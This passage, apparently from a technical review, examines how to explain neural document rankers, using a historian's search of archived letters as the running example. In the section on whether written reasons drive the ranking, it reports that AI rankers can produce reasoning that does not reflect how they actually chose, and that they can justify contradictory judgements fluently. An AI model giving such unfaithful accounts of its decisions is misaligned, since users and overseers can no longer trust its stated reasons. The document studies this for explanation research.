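A large language model has many more parts to examine. In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They asked the model whether a document answers a query and, separately, whether the first of two documents is more relevant than the second. In both cases, it had to answer "yes" or "no".

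Adding one word rarely makes an irrelevant document relevant, so Liu and colleagues swapped whole documents. For each of 100 web queries, they ran the model once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then repeated the second run with some values copied from the first and measured how far the answer moved from "no" towards "yes".

The results suggest that the model works in stages. In the early layers, the values at the document and query tokens mattered most. In the middle layers, those at the instruction tokens did, and from layer 15 onwards, those at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The pattern was similar for both types of question, on a second dataset and in two other language models of about the same size.

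Few individual heads had a strong effect. Heads 15.4 and 31.1 changed the answer most, and head 31.1 appears to produce the "yes" or "no" itself. Other heads, such as 8.11 and 10.2, connect the query with the document, but copying the values of any one of them recovered only about a tenth of the difference.

Liu and colleagues then switched off groups of heads by replacing their output with an average. The table shows the results for questions about a single document. F1 measures how correct the judgements are, and random answers would score about 0.5.

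| Heads switched off | Relevance judgements (F1) | Reranking (nDCG) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 20 most influential at the document | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 most influential at the query | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 20 most influential at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 20 most influential at the last token | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| All four influential groups | 0.47 | 0.51 |

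Switching off fewer than a tenth of the heads made the judgements useless and lowered the reranked list's score to 0.51, the same as the BM25 list it started from. The comparison with random heads makes this convincing evidence that the selected heads are necessary. But most of the drop came from switching off heads at the last token, which may be needed to give any answer at all. Switching off the heads at the document did almost no harm, perhaps because other parts of the model hold the same information.

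The experiment also shows little about what makes a document relevant. The two documents differed in every respect, so the copied values could reflect their topic, style or vocabulary. A historian would learn that information about letter C passes through the middle layers, but not whether "dockers" or "downed tools" made the difference. Liu and colleagues describe their analysis as concerning how the model handles the task rather than meaning or knowledge.

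### Learning to attend to rare words

Perlman and colleagues looked more directly for familiar signals of relevance. They studied RankLLaMA, a reranker based on Llama 2, and compared it with the same model before it was trained to rank. Its developers had trained it with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds small trainable corrections. Perlman and colleagues could therefore remove the corrections from the attention heads in some layers and keep them in others.

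On 50 queries, each with one relevant document and 99 random ones, the corrections raised nDCG from 0.199 to 0.911. Keeping the attention corrections in only six neighbouring layers between layers 10 and 18 still raised it by more than 0.4, over half of the full gain of 0.712. Removing the attention corrections from the middle of the network also did the most harm. The corrections to the feed-forward networks stayed in place throughout, however, so part of that 0.4 may come from them.

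Perlman and colleagues then measured how training changed attention. Tokens in layers 8 to 19 attended more to rare words, and document words in layers 8 to 22 attended more to query words. Attention between identical words mostly fell from layer 11 onwards, which doesn't fit a simple account of word matching. Perlman and colleagues suspect that the model learned to match words by meaning, but they did not measure this.

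The layers where attention to rare words grew most were also the ones where training helped most, with a correlation of 0.92. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure comes from overlapping groups of six layers, each sharing five with the next. Any two quantities that peak in the middle of the network would also be strongly correlated. "Rare" here covers nearly every word except the 180 or so most common ones. Perlman and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. To show that attention to rare words improves the ranking, they would have to change that attention directly, as Lu and colleagues did when they edited the importance of a word.

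### Finding names for an embedding

Studies of attention heads don't show what each number in a dual encoder's vectors represents. In the earlier example, letter D, about lightning, had the vector (0.6, 0.0, 0.8) for ports, labour disputes and weather. The rotation turns this into (0.42, −0.42, 0.80), whose numbers no longer match the three topics one to one.

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that are easier to interpret than the positions in the vector. Here it might learn two directions: (0.71, −0.71, 0), which is active in texts about ports, and (0, 0, 1), which is active in texts about weather. It could then express letter D as 0.6 × "ports" + 0.8 × "weather", and the parts of the score would be readable again.

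The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns the vector into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and sets all but the largest to zero. A decoder multiplies each remaining feature by its learned direction and adds the results to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors. Limiting the number of active features makes each one more likely to represent something specific.

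Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors of SimLM, a dual encoder, using 8.8 million web passages and half a million queries. Each autoencoder has 24,576 features. To name a feature, they gave a language model the passages in which the feature was most active and asked what those passages had in common. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, the most active feature was "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960".

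They tested the features by showing a language model nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. They also searched with the rebuilt vectors to see how much information had been lost. They scored the searches with the measure that Nogueira and Cho used, which is based on the position of the first relevant passage. SimLM's original vectors scored 0.411.

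| Active features per text, on average | Search score | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.328 | 86% |
| 48 | 0.338 | 83% |
| 64 | 0.347 | 81% |
| 128 | 0.371 | 76% |

With fewer active features, each one is easier to interpret, but the rebuilt vectors lose more of the information the ranker uses. Park and colleagues based their explanations on the version with 32 features, which was the easiest to interpret but reproduced the vectors least accurately.

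People could use the descriptions, however. Given only the names and strengths of a passage's features, they picked the right passage out of ten 94% of the time, though this was fairly easy because the other nine were random. In a harder test, people saw a query, two passages and their features, and predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher. They were right 90% to 94% of the time, but there was no comparison group without the features. In some pairs, SimLM had ranked an irrelevant passage in its top 1,000 above a relevant one. People predicted this mistake 92% of the time, which would be difficult if they were only judging relevance themselves.

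Park and colleagues also searched with the features in place of words, using a formula modelled on BM25. This scored 0.368, against 0.183 for BM25. On 988 queries for which BM25 had missed the right passage entirely, the feature search scored 0.143, compared with 0.185 for SimLM's original vectors. One of these queries used the word "womb" while the right passage said "uterus", and the two shared a feature named "Uterine anatomy and health significance". This is the kind of explanation needed for letter C.

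Some names are less helpful. A query about when the fall starts activated a feature named "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends", probably because Autumn is also a woman's name. A historian who saw this name beside a search result would be confused, even if the feature had worked well.

Real scores also split less neatly than the one for letter D. With vectors of 768 numbers, at most 768 directions can be at right angles to each other, so many of the 24,576 feature directions must overlap. A feature of the query can therefore add to the score through a different feature of the document. An explanation that lists only the features the query and document share leaves out these contributions.

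### Removing a feature

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, argue that a plain sparse autoencoder misses meanings that a document only implies, such as its main point or what someone might use it for. To capture these, they had a language model write a summary of each training document, a description of its purpose, and a set of questions and answers about it. They then trained three small networks to predict the vectors of these texts from the document's original vector. Once trained, the networks produce these vectors almost instantly, without the language model.

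Xetrieval trains one sparse autoencoder on all these kinds of vectors. Its explanation lists the features active in both the query and at least one version of the document. For a question about Marx's theory of profit and a passage about employers and wages, the plain autoencoder found "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval found "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution".

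Xetrieval's list is more informative, but the last two features were active only in the additional vectors. The ranker's score depends on the original vector alone, so these two features could describe the passage well without having influenced its rank.

Cai and colleagues address this by changing the original vector, either erasing the part that lies along the directions of the selected features or keeping only that part. They then compare the result with the query again. They measure similarity by the cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1. For letter D and "harbour strike", the cosine is 0.50. If "ports" is the selected feature, erasing it leaves only weather and lowers the cosine to 0.10. Keeping only "ports" removes the weather and raises the cosine to 0.70. If a feature made no difference to the score, erasing it would not lower the cosine and keeping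 only that feature would not raise it.

On all seven datasets, erasing Xetrieval's features lowered the similarity more than erasing the plain autoencoder's, and keeping only Xetrieval's raised it more. Features that were active in the document but not shared with the query had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the selected features matter to the ranker, and it addresses much of the worry about the Marx example. However, the comparison slightly favored Xetrieval. Both methods used the same number of features for each document, but Xetrieval could select its strongest shared features, while the plain autoencoder used all of its own. The test also changed whole sets of features at once, so it could miss one irrelevant name in a list that is influential as a whole.

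The two projects tested different things:

| | Park and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder explained | SimLM | e5-large |
| Documents for training the autoencoder | 8.8 million web passages | 84,860 Stack Exchange documents, plus generated texts |
| Active features per text | 32 in the explanations | 256 |
| Who judged the features | People and a language model | A language model |
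| Link to the ranking | Searches with rebuilt vectors, and people's predictions | Erasing or keeping features in the original vector |

Cai and colleagues also strengthened or weakened features across a whole search task. They used 30% of the queries to find features that relevant pairs shared more often than irrelevant ones, and tested the changes on the other 70%. Weakening these features worsened the results on most datasets, while strengthening them maintained or improved the results. The exception was a collection of tweets, possibly because they are short and cover many topics. An archive's letters vary a lot too, so a single set of adjustments may not suit them.

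Both methods need the ranker's vectors, which an archive can't get from a supplier that provides only a list of results. Features also depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder. One trained on web passages or Stack Exchange may have a feature for labour disputes but none that separates a strike from a lockout, so the label would hide a difference that the historian cares about. Cai and colleagues advise that specialised subjects and new languages may require retraining on representative texts. For the historian's collection, those texts would be the letters themselves, and 10,000 letters may be too few.

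## Can a ranker be built to show its own reasons?

Sparse autoencoders label a dual encoder's numbers after training, and some of the labels fit badly. Another approach is to restrict how a ranker calculates its score so that people can read the parts from the start. BM25 works this way, and several neural rankers are designed to keep this property while still finding letters like C. Other rankers use a language model that writes its reasons in sentences. All of these except BM25 still contain a neural network, so they should be judged by how much of the calculation the reader can follow.

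### Weights on real words

SPLADE keeps BM25's index and its sum over words, but a neural network chooses the words and their weights. This is called learned sparse retrieval, "sparse" because nearly all of a text's weights are zero. SPLADE is built on BERT, which was first trained to guess words hidden from a sentence. *LLMs as Sparse Retrievers* (2025) describes how SPLADE uses the part of BERT that makes these guesses to turn each token's vector into one number for every entry in BERT's vocabulary. SPLADE then sets negative numbers to zero, shrinks large ones with a logarithm, and combines the results across tokens into one weight per entry for the whole text.

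A word can therefore get a weight without appearing in the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a document about neural networks that also gets a weight for "deep learning". The relevance score is the dot product of the query's weights and the document's. For "harbour strike" and letter C, it might look like this, with invented weights:

| Token | Weight in the query | Weight in letter C | Product |
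|---|---|---|---|
| strike | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.44 |
| port | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| harbour | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| dock | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| ; | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | 4.66 |

The search page could show the historian this table, which accounts for the score exactly. The page would have to mark the words SPLADE added, or the historian would look for "strike" in the letter and not find it. The table doesn't show why letter C got 0.9 for "strike". That number comes from BERT, and explaining it would take the same methods as explaining the output of any other neural network.

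The semicolon in the table is realistic. *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations* (2021) found that SPLADE adds many sensible words to queries, such as "hormone" and "definition", but can also give weight to punctuation. *Understanding Wacky Weights* (2026) found that several versions of SPLADE add unrelated names, punctuation and very common words. Versions trained on other data or built on another language model add different oddities, such as tokens in non-Latin scripts.

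These tokens help SPLADE rank better on test sets similar to the training data. *Understanding Wacky Weights* traces them mainly to the size of the vocabulary and to the training penalty that keeps most weights at zero. *The Role of Vocabularies in Learning Sparse Representations for Ranking* (2025) suggests that training gradually turns the vocabulary into the model's own code for ranking. If so, even a sensible entry like "port" may not mean quite what a reader would assume. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that the odd tokens help.

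On the BEIR test sets, which differ from the training data, removing the odd tokens made hardly any difference, often no more than removing random ones. An archive's letters are also unlike web questions, so an archive could try deleting these tokens from its index. The explanation would then still match the score. If the archive only hid the tokens on the results page, part of the score would be unexplained.

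SPLADE can use an ordinary keyword index, but the words it adds make searches slower. *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations* found about four times as many different terms in SPLADE's queries as in those of uniCOIL, a similar method, and the engine has to read an index list for each term. The added words also make it harder to explain why a letter is missing from the results. A letter scores zero only if it shares no weighted token with the query, and a shared semicolon could be enough to give it a score.

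### The best match for each query word

ColBERT uses its token vectors in what researchers call late interaction. For each query token, it finds the most similar token in the document, and it adds up these best similarities:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of the query's token i, and dⱼ is the vector of the document's token j. For letter C, the best matches might be these:

| Query word | Best match in letter C | Similarity | Similarity if "dockers" is deleted |
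|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | port | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| strike | downed | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Total | | 1.47 | 1.13 |

A results page could draw lines from "harbour" to "port" and from "strike" to "downed", which most people would understand at once. But deleting "dockers" from the letter lowers the score by 0.34, even though it is not the best match for either word. BERT computes the vector for "downed" from the whole sentence, and without "dockers" the word could refer to drinking. The lines show where ColBERT measured the match but may miss evidence elsewhere in the letter. This may be one reason the features in *NEAT-IR*, which mostly describe matching words, explained so little of the variation in ColBERT's scores.

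ColBERT also pads short queries with blank tokens, usually to a length of 32, and adds each blank's best match score to the sum. So for a two-word query, most of the numbers in the sum don't come from any word the historian typed. The table above leaves these numbers out, as most displays would.

The main drawback is storage. ColBERT usually keeps 128 numbers per token, so a letter of 300 tokens takes 38,400 numbers, 50 times as many as a single vector of 768. Compression reduces this. Even without compression, 10,000 letters would fit on an ordinary computer, but the extra storage would be noticeable for a national archive.

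### Choosing the sentences first

In a select-then-rank model, a selector chooses a few sentences from each document and a ranker scores only those. For letter C, the page could highlight "The dockers downed tools at the port" and accurately label it as the only text the ranker used. Scoring fewer sentences also speeds up a slow cross-encoder and helps with letters that exceed its length limit, but the ranking suffers if the selector misses the important sentence.

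However, the selected sentence isn't necessarily the reason for the score. The ranker is still a neural network, so the highlight doesn't show whether "dockers" or "port" mattered. The selector has also read the whole letter, and its choice can pass on information that the sentence doesn't contain. For example, if the two parts are trained together, the selector might start picking the date line whenever the rest of a letter describes a strike, and the ranker would learn to give date lines high scores. The ranker would have read only the highlighted date, but the historian couldn't tell from it why the letter scored well. Training the two parts separately makes this less likely.

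A sentence can also be sufficient for a score without being necessary for it. If a curator deleted the highlighted sentence, the selector might choose "No ship has been unloaded since Monday" instead, and the score might hardly change. The highlight is best understood as a limit on what the ranker used, which is still more information than an ordinary cross-encoder provides.

### One curve per feature

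An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each named feature and adds them up:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each function f is a curve that the model learns from judged examples and that anyone can plot. Suppose an archive's ranker uses the BM25 score, the length of the letter and whether an archivist has described it individually:

| Feature | Letter A | Contribution | Letter B | Contribution |
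|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 score | 9.25 | 2.0 | 5.77 | 1.4 |
| Length in words | 300 | −0.2 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Described individually | yes | 0.3 | no | 0 |
| Total | | 2.1 | | 1.5 |

Letter A is ahead by 0.6 on BM25 and 0.3 on its description, and behind by 0.3 on length. A curator who thinks the ranker penalises long letters too much can flatten the length curve and know exactly what will change. The calculation is also very fast. Google's hand-crafted signals give engineers much the same advantages.

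The model can only use features someone has thought of. To find letter C, this ranker would need a feature that captures meaning, such as a dual encoder's score. The reader would then see that a similarity of 0.85 added 1.5 to the letter's score, but not why the similarity was 0.85. The curves also become less trustworthy when features overlap. If BM25 and the dual encoder usually give high scores to the same letters, training can shift credit from one curve to the other without much effect on the ranking. And because each curve depends on one feature alone, the model can't learn, for instance, that length matters only in badly scanned letters.

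### Adjustments translated back into words

In *IMRNNs*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026) leave a trained dual encoder unchanged and add two small networks that adjust its vectors. The first network uses the query to transform every document's vector. The second computes a transformation from each document and applies the average of these transformations to the query's vector. The system then ranks the documents by the cosine between each document's adjusted vector and the adjusted query vector.

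To explain an adjustment, the system subtracts a document's old vector from its new one and looks for vocabulary tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the difference. For the question "What currency is used in Mexico?", the tokens were "Airport", "Peso" and "Mexico" for a page about the peso, and "Raining", "Innate" and "Sky" for an irrelevant page about weather forecasts. The peso page's cosine fell from 0.94 to 0.87, while the weather page's fell from 0.39 to 0.05. The peso page rose from second place to first.

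For letter C, a historian might see "port", "labour" and an odd token such as "Airport". Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that some tokens are spurious and that people often have to filter them out, but they have no systematic way to do this. One likely cause of the spurious tokens is that the token vectors come from the encoder's input table, while the adjustments apply to its outputs, and a direction may not mean the same thing in both.

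A larger problem is that the words describe only the adjustment. The page about the peso already had a cosine of 0.94 from the original dual encoder, which the method doesn't explain. Saxena and colleagues present the tokens as the concepts that drove the ranking, but they support this only with selected examples. They didn't test whether suppressing the "peso" direction would change the ranking, the kind of test Cai and colleagues ran on their features.

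The adjustments improve the ranking. On three general test sets, they raised the average nDCG of one dual encoder from 0.70 to 0.74. On financial questions, where that encoder was weak, they raised its score only from 0.20 to 0.22, while a competing method reached 0.33. Every query changes every document's vector, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the collection. That would hardly matter for 10,000 letters, but Saxena and colleagues warn of difficulties above 10 million documents.

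### Rankers that write before they rank

A reasoning reranker writes out its reasoning before it answers. For letter C, it might write that dockers stopping work at a port amounts to a harbour strike, and then answer "true". If the model's scores for the next token are 4 for "true" and 1 for "false", the letter's relevance score is exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(1)) = 0.95. A historian could read the reasoning beside the result, which seems to be what people want from an explanation.

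In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same 386,000 examples, one with the written reasoning and one without it. The models trained without the reasoning generally ranked better. Earlier results had suggested that reasoning improved the ranking. *Rank1* (2025) reported an nDCG of 0.488 on the biology questions in BRIGHT, about twice the 0.243 of an earlier method based on GPT-4o, but the models in that comparison differed in more than whether they reasoned.

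They then switched off the reasoning in models trained to use it, by replacing it with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking". This raised the average nDCG on BRIGHT from 0.278 to 0.308 for the largest model, which has seven billion parameters, but lowered it from 0.156 to 0.116 for the smallest.

The distribution of scores suggests why reasoning can hurt. In one test, the model trained without reasoning gave 11% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9. The reasoning model gave almost no passages a score in that range, and scored 29% above 0.9. Once it has written that a passage is relevant, it answers "true" with near certainty, so a perfect match and a partial one get nearly the same score. If 30 letters all score about 0.99, the model may give a sensible reason why each is relevant, but it doesn't explain why one ranks above another.

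Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, also tested models that read all the candidates and write out a complete ranking. Reasoning hurt these models too, but much less. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, found that reasoning worsened ranking in models that score one document at a time, at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with one small exception on BRIGHT. They also used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning models to better separate relevant from irrelevant passages. These models then matched the non-reasoning models at this task in eight of nine comparisons but still ranked worse.

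*Rank-R1* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for reasoning. Its model reasons about a set of documents and picks the most relevant one, and training rewards it for picking correctly. The table compares results on BRIGHT, but only figures in the same row are comparable, because training and candidates differed between experiments.

| Experiment | What the model does | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
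|---|---|---|---|
| Jedidi and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Scores one document | 0.310 | 0.278 |
| Lu and colleagues, 8 billion | Scores one document | 0.268 | 0.207 |
| Lu and colleagues, 8 billion | Ranks a whole list | 0.271 | 0.259 |
| Chen and colleagues, 32 billion | Scores one document | 0.246 | 0.230 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, 14 billion | Picks the best of a set | 0.167 | 0.205 |

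Part of the gain in the last row comes from a weak baseline. The model without reasoning scored 0.180 on BRIGHT before it was trained to rank, and training on web questions lowered that score. The reasoning model still beats 0.180, and it used less than a fifth as much training data, but it did slightly worse on ordinary web questions than the trained model without reasoning. Reasoning may do less harm when a model picks one document from a set, because that task doesn't need finely graded scores. This kind of reranker might well be worth having for a historian with a difficult question.

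Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the answer. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) describes a reranker that keeps returning to settled decisions, changing the order slightly and then changing it back without new evidence. It also found that shorter reasoning could save time without making the ranking worse. *TFRank*, by Fan, Chen and colleagues, goes further and aims for "think-free" ranking, because written reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computation. If think-free ranking becomes the usual solution, historians will lose written reasoning they could have read, for reasons unrelated to explanation.

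### Do the written reasons drive the ranking?

Zhuang and colleagues argue that visible reasoning makes their model's choices easier to explain, but they didn't test this. Their training rewards a correct choice in the right format, regardless of what the reasoning contains. A model could therefore pick letter A because of its length, write reasoning about dockers instead, and still get the full reward.

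Chen and colleagues tried to measure how putting a judgement into words affects ranking. They trained a model to give its answer, write its reasoning and then repeat the answer. Ranking passages by the probability of the first answer gave an nDCG of 0.727 on a set of web questions, while ranking by the second gave 0.682. On BRIGHT, nDCG fell from 0.220 to 0.195. They conclude that the reasoning blurs fine differences between documents, because text can't hold all the information in the model's internal values. This is plausible, but the model may simply copy its first answer with near certainty, which would blur the differences even if the reasoning were perfect.

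*RE3RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea, on the premise that putting a judgement into words can distort it. One language model writes out its reasoning about 50 candidates. A second model reads the candidates and the reasoning, and the system scores each candidate by how much attention it receives from the reasoning in two selected attention heads. With four billion parameters, RE3RANK reached an average nDCG of 0.822 on nine test sets, compared with 0.783 for a reasoning reranker eight times its size that writes out its ranking. This gap is only indirect evidence of distortion, because the two systems also differ in their training.

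In another experiment, more relevant to explanations, Yan and colleagues kept the second model fixed and replaced the reasoning with other text. The table shows the share of relevant candidates that reached the top three.

| Text used to score the candidates | Relevant candidates in the top three |
|---|---|
| The reasoning for a different question | 70.8% |
| The question in its usual place, with no reasoning | 72.2% |
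| "Let me look through the retrieved chunks", repeated | 74.5% |
| The question, moved to where the reasoning normally goes | 75.3% |
| The full reasoning | 76.7% |

Replacing the reasoning with an empty sentence, repeated to the same length, gave about half of the improvement from 72.2% to 76.7%. Yan and colleagues explain that each token's vector also holds information from everything before it, including the question and the candidates. The words of the reasoning still matter, though less than they seem to, since the full reasoning did best and the wrong reasoning did worst. Taking the names and answers a question needed out of the reasoning lowered the result by 0.6 points. Yan and colleagues also warn that nothing in the training keeps the reasoning readable, since it never has to reach the user.

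Research on language models is divided on whether they can explain their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection, because the model produces them by the same process as its answers and has no access to information about that process. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) collected cases in which nobody could have predicted the model's action from its written reasoning. It also cites earlier work showing that strong models may answer "yes" both to "Is X greater than Y?" and to "Is Y greater than X?". A ranker that compares letters in pairs could likewise place each of two letters above the other and give a fluent reason both times.

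*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations do help predict how they will answer related questions. They helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about its own behavior that other models lack. But people may benefit little from these explanations and become overconfident. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. With the explanations, their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

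### Explanations written for the results page

Some systems generate a short text for each result after ranking. *Generating Search Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to label which aspect of a query a document covers. For the query "badminton", the aspects might be rules, organisation and equipment. For "harbour strike", letter A might get the label "causes of the dispute" and letter C "dockers stop work".

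Anand and colleagues describe LiEGe, which writes the explanations for a whole list of results together. It can state every aspect that a document covers, or only what the document adds to the ones above it. The second version might help a historian who has read letter A by showing that letter B adds something about wages.

These labels can save time. In a user study in *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021), people who saw an explanation beside the usual extract judged relevance more accurately, and their correct answers took 35% less time. However, the researchers prepared the search results by hand and built their system for generating explanations only afterwards, so the study shows that good explanations can help but doesn't test how well the system writes them.

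But the labels don't explain the ranking, and Saha and colleagues point out that LiEGe isn't meant to. Its developers trained it with section headings as the correct answers, so it learned to describe what a text is about. A label that describes only the letter and the query would stay the same if someone replaced the neural ranker with BM25 or sorted the letters by date. Putting such labels under the heading "Why this result?" would therefore mislead people. "What this letter covers" would be an accurate heading.

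### Build it readable, or explain it afterwards?

The case for readable designs is that explanations made afterwards are approximations. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that an explanation matching a complex model completely would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in places. Saxena and colleagues make a similar objection to the keyword queries that imitate neural rankings. The problem can be serious, as it was with DeepSHAP, whose word lists changed with the choice of reference. SPLADE's table of products needs no reference, because the products add up to the score.

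One argument for explaining strong rankers afterwards is that a readable ranker is little use to a historian if it misses letter C. Another is that most archives can't build their own ranker and have to explain whatever their supplier offers. None of the neural designs above is fully readable either, because SPLADE's weights, ColBERT's vectors and the selector's choices all come from networks that also need explaining afterwards.

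A ranker that is only partly readable is still easier to explain than one that isn't readable at all. With a cross-encoder, the question "Why did letter C rank second?" has no single answer. If the ranker instead adds up term weights, a curator can ask the much narrower question of why letter C has a weight of 0.9 for "strike", and can investigate it by deleting "downed tools" and checking the weight again. Written reasoning doesn't narrow the question in this way, because the score is not a sum of contributions from each sentence.

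The choice can also differ between stages of one system. If SPLADE selects the candidates and a cross-encoder reorders them, staff can say exactly which words brought letter C into the first 100. They need an approximate explanation only for its final position. Historians who fear missing a letter would probably accept this more readily than the reverse.

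## Are the explanations faithful, and do they help people?

Staff who can only approximately explain a cross-encoder's ranking need to know how accurate their explanation is. A wrong explanation can look just like a right one, and nobody has a set of correct explanations of a neural ranker to check it against. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the text, rebuilding the ranking or building a ranker whose rules they already know. They also need experiments with people, because a historian may find a faithful explanation useless or an unfaithful one very convincing.

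### Deleting the credited words

If "dockers" accounts for letter C's high score, deleting the word should lower the score. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes two widely adopted measures based on this idea. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output after deleting the words the explanation credits, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting all the other words, so lower is better.

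The two measures can disagree. In the earlier example, a cross-encoder gave letter C a probability of 0.80, which fell to 0.70 without "dockers" and 0.72 without "port". Suppose one explanation credits only "dockers" and another only "port", and the probabilities for each word on its own are as follows.

| Credited word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
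|---|---|---|---|---|
| dockers | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| port | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

"Dockers" is the more faithful explanation when measured by comprehensiveness, but "port" is more faithful when measured by sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that because measures can disagree like this, developers' and auditors' judgments of which explanation is more faithful depend partly on the measure used.

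Comprehensiveness also depends on an explanation's length. An explanation that credits both words scores 0.65, and one that credits the entire letter would score even higher without explaining anything. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) controls for this by deleting the same number of words for every method it compares. It also uses a simpler yes-or-no version of the test, which records only whether the model's answer changes. The equivalent for a ranker would be to check whether letter C leaves the top ten, but this would miss a fall from first place to ninth.

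A more serious weakness is that a letter cut down to the word "port" is unlike anything in the ranker's training data. Its score might be low because the evidence is gone, or because the ranker handles fragments of text badly. Deleting the same number of random words gives a useful but imperfect comparison, because the credited words are often nouns and verbs, whose removal disrupts a sentence more. The test also favours explanations that were themselves produced by deleting words.

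### Rebuilding the order from the explanation

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024) took 54 web queries and used occlusion to find the part of each top document that most affected its score. They treated this part as the explanation and had the same ranker score each document again from it alone. They measured consistency as Kendall's tau between the new and original orders, averaged over the queries. Because they explained every ranker by occlusion, the test compares rankers, not methods of explanation.

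They conclude that more complex rankers mostly give less consistent explanations. The table shows their results for the top ten documents. The first two columns of figures come from short passages, and the last from full documents averaging 56 sentences.

| Ranker | One sentence from a passage | Six five-word extracts from a passage | One sentence from a full document |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
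| ColBERT | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| TCT-ColBERT (dual encoder) | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| monoT5 (cross-encoder) | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| monoELECTRA (cross-encoder) | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The conclusion fits only the five-word extracts, where BM25 beats all four neural rankers. With one sentence per passage, two of the four beat BM25, and on full documents all four do. The neural rankers scored each full document by its best chunk of three sentences, so one sentence could make up a third of the text behind the score. If BM25 scored whole documents, as it normally does, one sentence would be a much smaller part of the text behind its score.

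BM25's figures are the best reason for caution. We can explain a BM25 ranking completely with a small table of sums, yet its consistency on full documents is only 0.17. About 26 of the 45 pairs kept their order, when guessing would give 22 or 23. The measure therefore mostly shows how much of a ranking depends on one short extract. A ranker that uses evidence from a whole letter would score badly even if every step were easy to follow.

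Every ranker was less consistent with five-word extracts than with sentences. Consistency fell by 0.10 for both BM25 and the dual encoder. Bad grammar can't explain BM25's drop, because BM25 ignores word order. The other three neural rankers lost between 0.15 and 0.17, and the extra loss may come from scoring fragments rather than full sentences.

Pandian and colleagues also measured how closely the extracts resembled passages that people had marked as relevant, which tests agreement with people rather than faithfulness. The dual encoder scored highest, but all five rankers were close together, between 0.18 and 0.21.

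Language models can also mark different parts of a document as relevant than people do. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, asked several models to mark the relevant passages in Wikipedia articles for 120 queries and compared these with the passages human assessors had highlighted. The models' choices often differed from the assessors', especially when only a small part of a long article was relevant. A docker's letter with one sentence about the strike would be such a case.

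A similar test for keyword queries that imitate a neural ranking measures how much the two lists of results overlap. In *ir_explain*, a paper about a free software library of explanation methods, Saha, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment by Llordes and colleagues. For five neural rankers, the rank-biased overlap was between 0.49 and 0.52 in the original experiment, but only 0.38 to 0.42 in the repeat. Randomness in the method may be part of the reason, but nobody has yet established the cause.

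A good overlap doesn't guarantee sensible words either. For the question "what is the daily life of thai people", one method approximated a dual encoder's ranking well with a query that included "put", "though" and "vast". For a question about the causes of stroke, another method's words included "uncommon", "list" and "well". As in Singh and Anand's tests, the words may have matched the ranker's order by accident, though they could also reflect something odd that the ranker does.

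### Similar texts and known rules

Two nearly identical documents should get nearly identical explanations. *ir_explain* includes a small test of this with EXS, the search system that explains a document's rank with word weights. The researchers took a passage about daily life in Thailand and the importance of *sanuk*, or having fun, and made a few small edits, such as changing "several persons" to "multiple persons". They then used EXS to explain both versions. Only three of the ten words in one explanation also appeared in the other. One of them, "important", counted in the passage's favour before the edits and against it afterwards.

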